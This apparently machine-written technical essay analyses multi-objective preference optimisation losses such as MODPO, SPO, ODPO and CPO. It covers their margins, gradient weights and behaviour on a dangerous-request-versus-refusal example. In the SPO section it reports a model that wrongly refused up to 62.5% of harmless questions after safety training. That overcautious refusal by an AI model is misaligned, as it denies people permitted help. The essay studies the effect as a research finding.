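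In the task of writing positive film reviews, negative reviews scored between 0 and 0.5 and positive ones between 1.5 and 2. Two reviews of the same kind therefore always had an offset below −0.69, while a positive and a negative review had an offset above zero. So the logarithm mostly made training ignore near ties. A negative offset in ODPO means that the preference is weak, whereas a negative margin in MODPO means that the auxiliary objectives favour the rejected response. (Sun and colleagues list ODPO among the methods with a fixed margin, but its offset varies from pair to pair.)

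For the film-review task, Amini and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence from the reference model. ODPO supplied every point on the Pareto front with 5,000 or 10,000 preference pairs and two thirds of the points with 7,500. In the toxicity task, ODPO cut toxicity almost in half when trained on 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely changed it. The gain was less clear for summaries. At five sampling temperatures, GPT-4 preferred ODPO's summary to DPO's in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons, but the test used only 100 prompts. None of these experiments involves two conflicting objectives.

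The score could combine several objectives, although Amini and colleagues used a single score in each task. In the A/B example, the weighted sums are 1 for answering (A) and 3 for refusing (B). ODPO would label B as preferred, so the label would agree with the weighted sum from the start. With the logarithm and $\alpha = 1$, the offset would be $\log(3 - 1) \approx 0.69$.

### SPO: a margin from the previous round

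Sequential preference optimisation (SPO) trains on one objective at a time. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, begin with ordinary DPO on the first objective, which turns the supervised model $\pi_0$ into $\pi_1$. The second round starts from $\pi_1$ and also uses it as the reference model. Its goal is to maximise the second reward while staying close to $\pi_1$ and keeping the first reward above a threshold. The ideal model is

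$$\pi_2^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_1(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big[\alpha R_1(x,y) + R_2(x,y)\big]\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the importance of preserving the first reward. Solving for $R_2$ and inserting it into the Bradley-Terry model, as in MODPO's derivation, gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(h_2 - \alpha h_1)\big].$$

Both gaps use the second-round labels for the pair. $h_2$ compares the new model with $\pi_1$, and $h_1$ compares $\pi_1$ with $\pi_0$. The margin is therefore $\alpha h_1$, which is negative when the first round moved the model towards the response labelled as rejected in the second round.

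Suppose training on the A/B pair starts with helpfulness and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry proportions. A leads by 2 after the first round. In the second round, B is the preferred response in most safety labels. For those labels $h_1 = -2$, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the margin is −0.2 and the ideal $h_2$ is $6 - 0.2 = 5.8$. B ends up ahead by $5.8 - 2 = 3.8$ relative to the original model.

Without the margin, B would end up ahead by 4, the sum of the two reward gaps. In theory, running plain DPO twice already gives the two objectives equal weight, because the second round's reference model contains the first reward. The margin only adds weight to the earlier objective. With four objectives and $\alpha = 0.1$, the final weights would be 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, from the first round to the last.

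Lou and colleagues found a much larger difference in practice. They trained Llama 2 models on pairs labelled separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and added refusals to the data to make the objectives conflict more. After a helpfulness round, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on harmlessness for five epochs (passes through the data) and tested it on 200 harmless questions. The model wrongly refused between 30.5% and 62.5% of them without the margin, depending on the epoch, and none with it. This is probably because refusals are nearly always preferred on safety, so those pairs keep pushing the model towards refusal in the second round. A negative margin reduces their weight.

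The margin reduced safety. GPT-4 preferred SPO's answers to those of the version without a margin on about 80% of the helpfulness prompts, but on only about 41% of the harmlessness prompts. In an artificial test with four objectives, each round rewarded responses that contained a different marker. About half of SPO's final responses contained all four markers. Without the margin, no final response contained the third marker, so none contained all four.

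### MODPO without the division by $w_k$

SPO gives the objective in the current round a weight of 1. MODPO's label objective also has a weight of 1 if a developer omits the division by $w_k$, as Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) did in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* They trained four language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on the models' own responses to prompts designed to provoke harm. Automated evaluators scored each response for helpfulness and safety. The more helpful response in each pair became the preferred one, and the safety scores supplied the margin.

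Saha and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.01 and safety 0.99. MODPO's gradient contains the factor $1/w_k$, here 100, and their first runs produced large updates. They removed the division, leaving

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(h - m)\big].$$

This changes the target as well as the size of the gradient. Let $d$ be the gap in the label objective's reward. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the loss is minimised at $h - m = d$, so the ideal gap is $m + d$ instead of $m + w_k d$. For the A/B pair at equal weights, the ideal gap moves from $-3 + 1 = -2$ to $-3 + 2 = -1$. With $\beta = 0.5$ and an indifferent reference model, the ideal model then refuses 88% of the time instead of 98%.

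The change matters most at small values of $w_k$:

| Nominal helpfulness weight | MODPO's ideal $h$ for A over B | Ideal $h$ without division | Helpfulness share of total weight without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 83% |
| 0.5 | −2 | −1 | 67% |
| 0.01 | −5.92 | −3.94 | 50.3% |

Saha and colleagues describe their weights as a "safety first approach", but without the division the two objectives count almost equally. With two objectives, the label objective's share is $1/(2 - w_k)$, which never falls below half, so a developer who varied $w_k$ from 0 to 1 would try only weightings that favour the label objective. Multiplying the whole loss by $w_k$ would also have removed the factor of 100, without changing the target.

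The printed formula weakens safety further because it also multiplies the margin by $\beta$. If the code does the same and the safety scores aren't scaled to compensate, the A/B target at $\beta = 0.5$ becomes $-1.5 + 2 = 0.5$, and the model favours answering. These targets also assume that each response in a pair is sometimes labelled the winner, but in Saha and colleagues' data the more helpful response always wins.

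On prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, safety improved by an average of 41.2% over the starting models, from which Saha and colleagues had removed earlier safety training. This result doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the division, because their main comparison varies the training data. It also doesn't show that the margin outweighed the labels, because the more helpful response may often have been the safer one too. In their example, a reply that declines to describe methods of suicide and offers a crisis line is more helpful than a bare refusal and equally safe.

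### CPO: several objectives in the label

Controllable preference optimisation (CPO) uses no margin. Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, combine the objectives when they decide which response to prefer. They first fine-tune a model on prompts with tags that state the desired scores, such as 5 for helpfulness. The second stage, controllable direct preference optimisation (CDPO), rates each response by

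$$R = \sum_i \omega_i\, g_i, \qquad g_i = \begin{cases} -\lambda_i\, |p_i - c_i| & \text{if the prompt sets a target } c_i,\\ p_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $p_i$ is the response's score on objective $i$, $\omega_i$ is the weight of that objective, and $\lambda_i$ sets how strictly the response must match the target. The response with the higher $R$ becomes the preferred response. The loss is plain DPO, $-\log \sigma(h_c)$, where $h_c$ is the usual implicit reward gap with the tags included in the prompt.

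Suppose A scores 5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety on a five-point scale, while B scores 2 and 5. Take equal weights and $\lambda = 1$ for safety. If the prompt specifies a safety score of 5, A gets $2.5 - 2 = 0.5$ and B gets 1, so B is preferred. If it specifies a safety score of 1, A gets 2.5 and B gets $1 - 2 = -1$, so A is preferred. The same two responses can therefore appear in the data with opposite labels, and the model can use the tag to distinguish the two cases. The response with the higher $R$ is always labelled as preferred, but the label doesn't record the size of the difference.

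One CPO model can serve users with different priorities, whereas MODPO trains a separate model for each set of weights, but the user or developer must still choose the right tag. Guo and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with GPT-4 scoring its answers from 1 to 10. The model scored 7.11 on helpfulness and 3.37 on harmlessness with the helpfulness tag, and 4.09 and 7.30 with the harmlessness tag. Their headline average of 7.69 across helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness uses the score from the run with the matching tag for each objective. The highest average with a single tag was 6.71, compared with 6.38 for plain DPO on the same data.

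Lou and colleagues also combined objectives in the label, as a baseline for SPO. They put harmlessness first and chose the winner at random when both responses were harmless. The 7-billion-parameter SPO model beat this baseline on all four test sets. However, the random labels discarded the helpfulness information in those pairs, so the comparison is weak evidence against combined labels in general.

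The names can mislead anyone comparing results. *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses "MODPO" for both Zhou and colleagues' method and CPO, but its baseline labelled "MODPO" is CDPO, so that baseline's scores are not evidence about MODPO's margin. The "CPO" in Sun and colleagues' comparisons is a third, unrelated method.

### Which losses have the same gradient problem

| Method | Logit | Source of the margin | Can the margin be negative? | Can several objectives set the label? | Training |
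|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO | $(h-m)/w_k$ | Auxiliary rewards | Yes | No | Joint |
| MODPO without division | $h-m$ | Auxiliary rewards | Yes | No | Joint |
| SPO, second round | $h_2-\alpha h_1$ | Implicit reward from the first round | Yes | No | Sequential |
| ODPO | $h-\Delta$ | Score that sets the label | Yes, with the logarithm | Yes, through a combined score | Single run |
| SimPO | Length-averaged gap $-\,\gamma_0$ | Constant | No | Not part of the method | Single run |
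| CDPO | $h_c$ | None | No margin | Yes | Joint, after supervised tuning |

Both versions of MODPO, and SPO after its first round, keep the label from one objective, but another objective can make the margin negative. The same gradient analysis therefore applies, and a negative margin lowers the gradient weight in all three. Lou and colleagues see the lower weight as protecting the earlier objective, while Badrinath and colleagues consider it a defect in MODPO.

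ODPO's loss has the same form, but when one score sets both the label and the offset, the margin cannot reflect a second objective that favours the rejected response. SimPO's margin is positive, so it never lowers a pair's gradient weight. The analysis doesn't apply to CDPO, which has no margin and can reverse the label when the combined score favours the originally rejected response.

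## The gradient argument against MODPO

The proposition in the MODPO paper establishes that a suitable model exists, but not that training will find it. Badrinath and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) address this gap with an argument about MODPO's gradient. They don't dispute the derivation of the loss, and in an appendix they derive one of the same form for their own method. But they write that they believe optimising it on its own to be "practically insufficient".

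### Deriving the gradient

For a single pair, the MODPO loss is $-\log \sigma(z)$ with the logit $z = (h-m)/w_k$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ with respect to $z$ is $-\sigma(-z)$. Since $m$ is fixed during training, the gradient of $z$ is the gradient of $h$ divided by $w_k$. Multiplying the two gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}} = -\frac{\beta}{w_k}\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{m-h}{w_k}\right) \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

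With $w_k = 1$ and $m = 0$, this is DPO's gradient. The bracketed term is the same in both methods and contains no auxiliary reward. Safety scores can therefore change the size of a pair's update but not its direction.

Badrinath and colleagues omit $w_k$ from the gradient. Their proportionality sign covers the missing factor in front, but the argument of $\sigma$ should also be divided by $w_k$. The omission makes their argument look weaker than it is. For the A/B pair at equal weights, the gradient weight at the start of training is $\sigma(-3) = 0.047$ without the division and $\sigma(-6) = 0.0025$ with it.

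### The direction is fixed

MODPO's gradient weight, like DPO's, is never negative, so if A is labelled the winner, the gradient always pushes A up relative to B, however much higher B's safety score is. Only a label with B as the winner can push B up relative to A.

*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives the DPO gradient as $(q - Y)$ times the gradient of the implicit reward gap. Here $q$ is the model's predicted probability that the first response wins, and $Y$ is 1 if the label names that response and 0 if it names the other. Since $q$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, $Y$ alone determines the sign of $q - Y$. MODPO's margin affects the gradient through $q$. For the A/B pair, $q$ is $\sigma(6) = 0.9975$ before the first step, because MODPO attributes so much of the difference between the responses to safety that the model already predicts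 a helpfulness label for A. When that label arrives, the gradient of the reward gap is multiplied by a factor of magnitude only 0.0025.

Reinforcement learning on the weighted sum behaves differently. A scores 1 and B scores 3, so if the model produces them equally often, the average score is 2. GRPO therefore makes A less likely and B more likely.

A method that gives each objective its own labels also avoids a fixed direction. If the labellers for two objectives disagree about a pair, at least one of the two expected updates must be non-zero, whatever the model currently predicts. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* concludes that filtering out conflicting pairs would remove exactly the pairs that guarantee a non-zero update. MODPO has no second label on the pair, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

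### The weight can vanish

The gradient also shrinks as the auxiliary objective favours the rejected response more strongly, because $m$ becomes more negative and the gradient weight $\sigma((m-h)/w_k)$ tends to zero. Badrinath and colleagues conclude that MODPO "simply cannot train the policy using gradient descent to optimize its objective".

Three versions of the A/B pair, which differ only in their safety scores, show how quickly this happens. In each, the label is A, A leads by 2 on helpfulness, both objectives have weight 0.5, $\beta$ is 0.5, and training has not started, so $h = 0$.

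| A's safety lead | $m$ | Gradient weight | Push relative to DPO | Ideal $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | 3 | 0.998 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.269 | 1.08 | 0.5 |
| −6 | −3 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | −2 |

The fourth column multiplies the gradient weight by the factor in front of it, which here is $\beta = 0.5$ in DPO and $\beta/w_k = 1$ in MODPO. DPO's total push is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ for every pair, while MODPO's is 1.0, 0.27 and 0.0025. In the last row, MODPO's push is about 100 times weaker than DPO's, but it is still towards A even though the ideal model favours B.

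At equal weights, once the gradient weight is small, each further point of safety deficit divides it by about 2.7. A lower helpfulness weight makes it shrink faster. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, the gradient weight for the original A/B pair is 0.18 and the push is a little under half of DPO's. At 0.2, the gradient weight is about $4 \times 10^{-11}$, which is still negligible after multiplying by $1/w_k = 5$.

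Badrinath and colleagues write that the weight vanishes when the auxiliary margin far outweighs the "preference margin". The latter is the model's current gap $h$, which starts at zero for every pair, not the labellers' actual preference. If A led by 7 on helpfulness instead of 2, the weighted sum would favour A by 0.5 and the label would be right, but the gradient weight at the start would still be 0.0025. A tiny weight is therefore a sign that safety strongly favours the other response, which may or may not be enough to outweigh the label.

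Now suppose A leads by only 0.5 on helpfulness and trails by 0.8 on safety. At equal weights, B's weighted sum is higher by 0.15. But the gradient weight is 0.31, and after the division by $w_k$, the initial gradient from a label for A is 1.24 times as large as in DPO. The fixed direction is the problem here, because it turns a substantial gradient the wrong way. The two halves of the argument therefore apply to different pairs, since a fixed direction does most harm when the conflict is mild and the weight vanishes only when it is severe.

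Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, derived a similar formula without considering multiple objectives. They wrote DPO and its variants in one general form, with the margin as a separate term. They found that the margin is the main control on the size of the gradient while the factor it controls stays positive. A margin too small gives little gradient to pairs the model ranks wrongly, which they call underfitting. In their classification, this can happen only when the margin is zero or negative. The A/B pair fits their description at the start of training if the reference model favours neither response.

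However, Deng and colleagues assume that the label is correct. They propose a margin that grows when the model disagrees with the label and drops to zero once the model ranks the pair as the label does. On the A/B pair, this would push the model harder towards answering the dangerous request. Their analysis confirms how a margin works, but a small gradient is a fault only if the label should be followed.

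### What "degenerates" means here

In the failure that Badrinath and colleagues describe, training barely happens on a severely conflicting pair, and the model stays close to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues saw a different kind of breakdown when they trained without the gradient weight.

Suppose that training uses plain gradient descent with small steps on only the A/B pair, that the label is always A, and that the bracket in the gradient keeps the same length throughout. By the time DPO opens a gap of 2 in A's favour, MODPO has opened one of 0.04. If the reference model produces A and B equally often, A's share of their combined probability rises to 98% under DPO and 52% under MODPO. A's share in the ideal model is 2%. MODPO would need about 640 times as many steps as DPO to reach a gap of 2.

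On this pair, the model learns the unsafe answer far more slowly under MODPO than under DPO, so the margin does protect it from a label that it should not follow. The failure is that the margin can't make that label move the model towards B. How bad this is depends on the reference model, because the trained model will mostly go on refusing or complying with dangerous requests as the reference model did.

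The calculation assumes plain gradient descent, but most developers use optimisers that rescale the gradient. Badrinath and colleagues trained with RMSprop, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. In a mixed dataset, the pairs with large gradients set this scale, so severely conflicting pairs still contribute almost nothing to the update. If nearly every pair were like A over B, the optimiser would enlarge the tiny gradients. The model could then move towards A at roughly DPO's pace, which is worse than not changing.

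### Which pairs steer the model

Because conflicting pairs contribute almost no gradient, the model learns mostly from the rest of the data. Take a batch with one copy of each of the three pairs from the earlier example, where response C is the safe explanation that beats both A and B. At the start of training, the gradient weights are 0.0025 for A over B, 0.73 for C over B and 0.999 for C over A. Under DPO, each pair would supply a third of the total weight. Under MODPO, A over B supplies 0.14%, and it would take about 300 copies of it to match one copy of C over B.

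The model can still learn the correct preference between A and B from the pairs on which the objectives agree, provided that the labels on those pairs come in the proportions that Bradley-Terry predicts. The ideal gap is 4 for C over A and 2 for C over B, so a model that gets both right must also favour B over A by 2, which is the correct gap for the conflicting pair that it ignored. Similar prompts may also help, because the network uses the same parameters for all of them. If the data contain many dangerous requests where the safer answer wins, the model may learn to avoid answers like A in general.

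But this help depends on the dataset, and the loss doesn't guarantee it. If A and B are the only two responses to a prompt and nothing similar appears elsewhere in the dataset, the model's odds between them stay close to the reference model's.

Conflicting pairs were common in the mixture of three general dialogue datasets that Badrinath and colleagues used for training. They scored the responses with an automatic toxicity classifier and a reading-level formula. By these measures, the preferred response was less safe than the rejected one in 22.2% of pairs and harder to read in 54.1%. Safety conflicts were this frequent even though the classifier flagged fewer than 5% of the responses as unsafe.

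Most of these conflicts must be mild, however. The safety count includes any difference above 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the combined auxiliary score also runs from 0 to 1. If the labels and the combined score had equal weight, $m$ could never fall below −0.5, nor the initial gradient weight below 0.27. The gradient weight would approach zero only if the label objective had a much smaller weight. At more balanced weights, the fixed direction is the more plausible cause of problems in data like these, because a mildly conflicting pair still contributes a substantial gradient.

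### How a low loss can hide the problem

The A/B pair starts training with a loss of only 0.0025. If one pair in five were like this, these pairs would add only 0.0005 to the average loss. A model could fit the other four fifths well, reach an average loss close to zero and still answer dangerous requests as often as the reference model.

On a pair with a label for A, the loss is lower for the untrained model than for the ideal one. The ideal model has a logit of 2 and a loss of 0.13, about 50 times the loss at the start of training. The loss on such pairs therefore can't be used to identify the better model.

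Zhou and colleagues take the opposite view. They write that there is "no significant difference in training dynamics" between MODPO and DPO, since both solve the same classification problem with different parameters. As evidence, they plot training accuracy for the two losses, and the curves look similar.

Training accuracy is a poor test of Badrinath and colleagues' claim. The usual definition counts a pair as correct when its logit is positive, which for A over B means any $h$ above −3. The reference model at 0, the ideal model at −2 and a DPO-like model at +2 would therefore all be counted as correct. The curves also average over every pair in the dataset, so they would look much the same whether or not training had stalled on the conflicting ones. The curves support the narrower conclusion that the margin does not make training unstable. Plotting $h$ on the conflicting pairs alone, or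 scoring the model's answers to those prompts, would be a better test.

### Gradient entanglement is a different problem

A separate line of research has found another fault in margin-based training, which is easy to confuse with the first. Both DPO and MODPO increase the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, but the loss does not require the preferred response to become more likely in absolute terms. Both probabilities can rise, or both can fall as long as the rejected one falls further.

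Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, traced this to what they call gradient entanglement. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step on one pair changes them by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big).$$

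For DPO, $C$ is the step size times $\beta$ times the gradient weight. The term $g_w \cdot g_l$ measures how much a change that raises the probability of one response also raises that of the other. If this term is smaller than both gradients' squared lengths, the preferred response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. If it lies between the two squared lengths, both probabilities move in the same direction.

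Suppose the squared gradient lengths are 1 for the preferred response and 4 for the rejected one, and the inner product of the gradients is 1.5. The preferred response's log-probability then changes by $-0.5C$ and the rejected one's by $-2.5C$. The gap widens by $2C$, so the loss improves even though the preferred response becomes less likely. If the lengths were exchanged, both log-probabilities would rise. Yuan and colleagues observed both outcomes when they trained on a dataset of summaries. The two log-probabilities mostly rose for Mistral 7B and fell for Llama 3 8B. They often found a longer gradient for the rejected response, which makes both log-probabilities fall.

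The overlap tends to grow when the two responses share more tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) finds that as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the loss becomes far more sensitive to it than to the preferred response's probability. If the responses share many tokens, the push to lower the rejected response's probability then lowers both probabilities late in training. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that a model can approach the minimum of the loss by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, whatever happens to the preferred one's.

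The lost probability may move to responses that appear in no pair. *MaPPO* (2025) reviews work on a "squeezing effect", in which DPO lowers the probability of nearly every response except the one that was already most likely under the model. If that response is poor, DPO can make it more common even when no training pair includes it.

All this applies to MODPO as well as DPO, because the general version of Yuan and colleagues' analysis covers losses with a constant inside $\sigma$, and MODPO's margin is a constant for each pair. The margin and the division by $w_k$ change $C$ but not the overlap or the two lengths, so they affect how far the responses move but not whether they move together.

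Entanglement therefore does the most harm on pairs where the weight has not vanished. On the A/B pair, $C$ is about 100 times smaller than in DPO, so any unwanted movement is tiny, and a refusal and a full answer probably share few tokens anyway. On the pair C over A, MODPO starts with a push four times as strong as DPO's, and two explanations of the same subject probably share many tokens. A step on that pair could raise the probability of A, the dangerous answer, while raising C's probability by more. It could also lower both probabilities. Yuan and colleagues propose two remedies, normalising the two gradients or restricting the loss to the tokens that matter. Either might help with pairs like C over A, but neither would let the safety score reverse the label on A over B.

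## Whether the argument defeats MODPO's guarantee

On the A/B pair, MODPO's derivation gives an ideal gap of −2, yet no label for A can push the model's gap below zero. Both results are correct. Badrinath and colleagues consider one labelled pair at a time, but the loss is averaged over a dataset, which can also contain labels for B. These labels push the model towards B at almost full strength. The guarantee therefore holds despite the argument if the data contain enough labels for B, and fails if they contain none.

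### The minimum of the expected loss

Let $h$ be the gap of A over B throughout, and let $m = -3$ be the margin for a label that names A. When a label names B, the two responses swap places in the loss, so $h$ and $m$ both change sign, and so does the logit. If a share $p$ of the labels name A, the expected loss on the pair is

$$L(h) = -p \log \sigma(z) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-z), \qquad z = \frac{h-m}{w_k}.$$

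Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, analyse plain DPO through a loss of the same two-sided form. The average push on $h$ has the same form as in plain DPO, with MODPO's logit in place of $h$:

$$p - \sigma\!\left(\frac{h-m}{w_k}\right).$$

The push vanishes when $\sigma(z) = p$. Under the Bradley-Terry model $p = \sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the gap in the label objective's reward. The logit must then equal $d$, which gives

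$$h^* = m + w_k d.$$

This is the gap that MODPO's derivation requires. The loss is convex in $h$, so it has no other minimum. For the A/B pair, $d = 2$ and $h^* = -3 + 1 = -2$.

Out of every 100 labels on this pair, an average of 88.1 are for A and 11.9 are for B. The table shows how strongly each group's labels affect training as $h$ falls from its starting value of 0.

| $h$ | Gradient weight of one label for A | Gradient weight of one label for B | Total for A | Total for B |
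|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 0.9975 | 0.2 | 11.9 |
| −1 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| −3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 44.0 | 6.0 |

At the start, each label for B has about 55 times the weight of each label for A, although there are about a seventh as many labels for B. The model moves towards B until the total weights on the two sides are equal, which happens at −2. Under plain DPO, every label would start with a weight of 0.5, so the totals would be 44 for A and 6 for B, and the model would move towards A. The safety scores therefore reverse the average direction of training on this pair, although they can't reverse the direction of any single label.

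The expected loss also ranks the models correctly. It is 0.37 for the ideal model ($h = -2$) and 0.72 for the untrained one ($h = 0$). The loss on a label for A alone gives the opposite ranking because it omits the labels for B, each of which has a loss of about 6 at $h = 0$.

### When every label names the same winner

If all the labels name A, then $p = 1$ and the loss is $-\log\sigma(2h+6)$, which keeps falling as $h$ grows and so has no minimum at any finite gap. The average push is positive everywhere, so training never moves the model towards B, and Badrinath and colleagues are right about one-sided labels.

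Plain DPO has a version of this problem. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider two responses of which labellers always prefer the first. Bradley-Terry can explain unanimous votes only with an infinite reward gap, so DPO's ideal model never produces the second response, however strong the KL penalty. They checked a similar case numerically with three responses, each pair compared once, and a consistent ranking. Over 18,000 training steps, DPO put all the probability on the top response at every penalty strength they tried. (They also report that DPO eliminates a response that never wins. But the dataset printed for that test doesn't contain the third response at all, so DPO's loss would give no reason to change its score.)

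One-sided labels overwhelm MODPO's auxiliary margin just as they overwhelm the KL penalty. The optimum is $m + w_k d$, and no finite $m$ can offset an infinite $d$. Taken literally, the labels imply that A is infinitely more helpful than B, and a model that maximised the weighted sum would choose A. The failure of MODPO's equivalence with RLHF therefore isn't due to an algebraic error. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same ideal model whenever the reward-fitting loss has a minimum, whether or not the preferences follow Bradley-Terry. They add this condition specifically to exclude infinite rewards, and one-sided labels violate it.

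In practice, though, one-sided labels usually distort RLHF less than MODPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that RLHF's reward models usually underfit such labels because developers regularise the models, which keeps the final model close to the reference model. With two objectives, underfitting also protects the minority view. Suppose that a separate helpfulness reward model scores A and B equally at first, and that training stops when it scores A 4 points higher. The weighted sum is then $0.5 \times 4 - 3 = -1$, which still favours refusing. RLHF would favour A only if the helpfulness gap exceeded 6.

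MODPO has no separate helpfulness reward. The model being trained implies one, $(h-m)/w_k$, which on this pair is already 6 before the first step, and one-sided labels can only raise it. Stopping early in RLHF keeps the helpfulness gap too small to outweigh safety. In MODPO, stopping early keeps the model close to the reference model, but the model never favours B more than the reference model did, whenever training stops.

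### How much depends on a few labels

The optimum with 12% contrary labels is far from the optimum with none. The values in the last column are again for $\beta = 0.5$ and a reference model that produces A and B equally often.

| Share of labels for B | Optimal $h$ | A's share of the joint probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3 | 0.2% |
| 11.9% (Bradley-Terry) | −2 | 2% |
| 5% | −1.53 | 4.5% |
| 1% | −0.70 | 20% |
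| 0.25% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.45 | 71% |
| 0 | no finite optimum | tends to 100% |

With 1% contrary labels, the model still moves in the right direction but covers only about a third of the distance. The break-even point is roughly one contrary label in 400. Small changes in the share of rare labels have a large effect because Bradley-Terry turns shares into log-odds. Cutting B's share of the labels from 1% to 0.1% changes the helpfulness gap by 2.3, as much as moving from an even split to 91% against 9%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues criticise this property in DPO, where a tiny increase in a preference near certainty counts as much as a large increase near 50%.

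A small sample makes the problem worse because its labels may well be unanimous even when people disagree. In Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' example, 80% of people prefer one response, but five labels all favour it about a third of the time. On the A/B pair, ten labels contain no vote for B 28% of the time, and there is then no finite optimum. They contain one vote for B 38% of the time and two votes 23% of the time, which give optimal gaps of −1.90 and −2.31 respectively. The estimate is therefore quite good as soon as there is one contrary label. A developer would need 24 labels on this pair to bring the chance of unanimity below 5%.

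The weight on helpfulness affects the size of the error, because the formula multiplies any error in the log-odds by $w_k$. At $w_k = 0.2$, the margin is −4.8 and the ideal gap is −4.4. With 1% contrary labels, the optimum is −3.9, a much smaller relative error than at equal weights. At low weights, the result depends heavily on whether contrary labels exist and only slightly on how many there are.

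### Where contrary labels come from

The most direct source is repeated annotation, in which several people judge the same pair and the dataset keeps every judgement. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) points out that popular preference datasets contain human disagreement, while methods such as DPO treat each label as certain. DPO's derivation allows for disagreement, because Bradley-Terry models noisy choices. The problem comes from the usual data format, which records one winner and one loser per pair and discards the minority judgements.

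The format of the preference data matters a lot. If five labellers judge the A/B pair and the dataset records only the majority's choice, B wins only 1.4% of the time, even though it receives 11.9% of individual votes. The optimal gap then rises from −2 to about −0.9, and A's share in the resulting model rises from 2% to 15%. Majority voting would improve many datasets, but here it removes most of the information that MODPO needs.

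Similar prompts can have the same effect as repeated labels. A dataset might contain 100 different dangerous requests, each with a single label and with an answer and a refusal that score like A and B. The answer would be preferred in about 88 of the labels and the refusal in 12. If the network treats all these requests alike, it effectively has one gap $h$ for the whole group, and the pushes add up exactly as they would for 100 labels on a single pair. The optimum is again close to −2.

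But a large network can also learn each prompt separately. In the extreme case where the prompts share nothing, the same plain gradient descent would bring the 12 prompts with contrary labels to −2 while the other 88 rose by about 0.005. The model would then keep moving past −2 on those 12, because their labels are one-sided too. The average over the prompts would not show that 12 end up too cautious and 88 hardly change. Real networks are between full sharing and none, and training for many passes over the same data makes memorisation more likely.

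Sharing also requires that the disagreement be unpredictable from the prompt. If labellers prefer refusals for questions about explosives and answers for questions about picking locks, the network can learn the difference. The labels on explosives then do not offset those on lock-picking, which still all mark the answer as preferred.

Labels from a reward model are often one-sided by construction. If the higher score always wins, as it did for Amini and colleagues and for Saha and colleagues, a response that leads by 2 on helpfulness gets 100% of the labels instead of 88%, and a response that leads by 0.1 also gets 100%. Similar prompts help only if the reward model ranks the refusal first on some of them. A developer can avoid this loss of information because the reward model has already measured the gap. The developer can draw each label at random with probability $\sigma(d)$, or include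 every pair in both orders, with weights 0.88 and 0.12 for a gap of 2. Including both orders makes −2 the exact minimum on the A/B pair without relying on similar prompts.

### Random labels

Zhou and colleagues propose a device that takes this idea to its limit. They intended it for problems that have reward functions but no human preference labels. The developer samples pairs of responses from the reference model, names the winner of each pair by a coin toss, sets $w_k$ to 1, and puts the whole weighted sum of rewards into the margin. The loss becomes

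$$-\log \sigma\big(h - m_{\mathrm{all}}\big),$$

where $m_{\mathrm{all}}$ is the difference between the two weighted sums. Coin tosses have a Bradley-Terry gap of zero, so the optimum is $h = m_{\mathrm{all}}$. For A and B this is $1 - 3 = -2$, the correct value again.

Half the labels now favour A and half favour B, so the labels carry no information. Zhou and colleagues accordingly call the reward in the margin "the only steering force". At the start of training, this reward gives each label for A a gradient weight of 0.12 and each label for B a weight of 0.88. Since the two labels are equally common, the larger weight makes the average update favour B. This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that a method can't follow its auxiliary rewards if they affect only the size of the updates.

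The coin tosses still need to balance out. If a pair gets only one toss and the network doesn't generalise between it and other pairs, its label is as one-sided as a human label. Tossing again on each pass through the data, or including both orders of each pair, fixes this. With both orders, the loss fits the model's gap to the reward gap, and Zhou and colleagues note the resemblance to losses that do this by regression.

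Zhou and colleagues tried random labels in an appendix that extends their two-objective experiments to three. The model answered questions from Wikipedia passages, and the objectives were relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, with weights in steps of a third. They report that MODPO's front dominated that of multi-objective RLHF. The result shows that margins alone can train a language model. It is weaker evidence about conflicting objectives, because they also observe that copying from the passage improves both factual accuracy and completeness.

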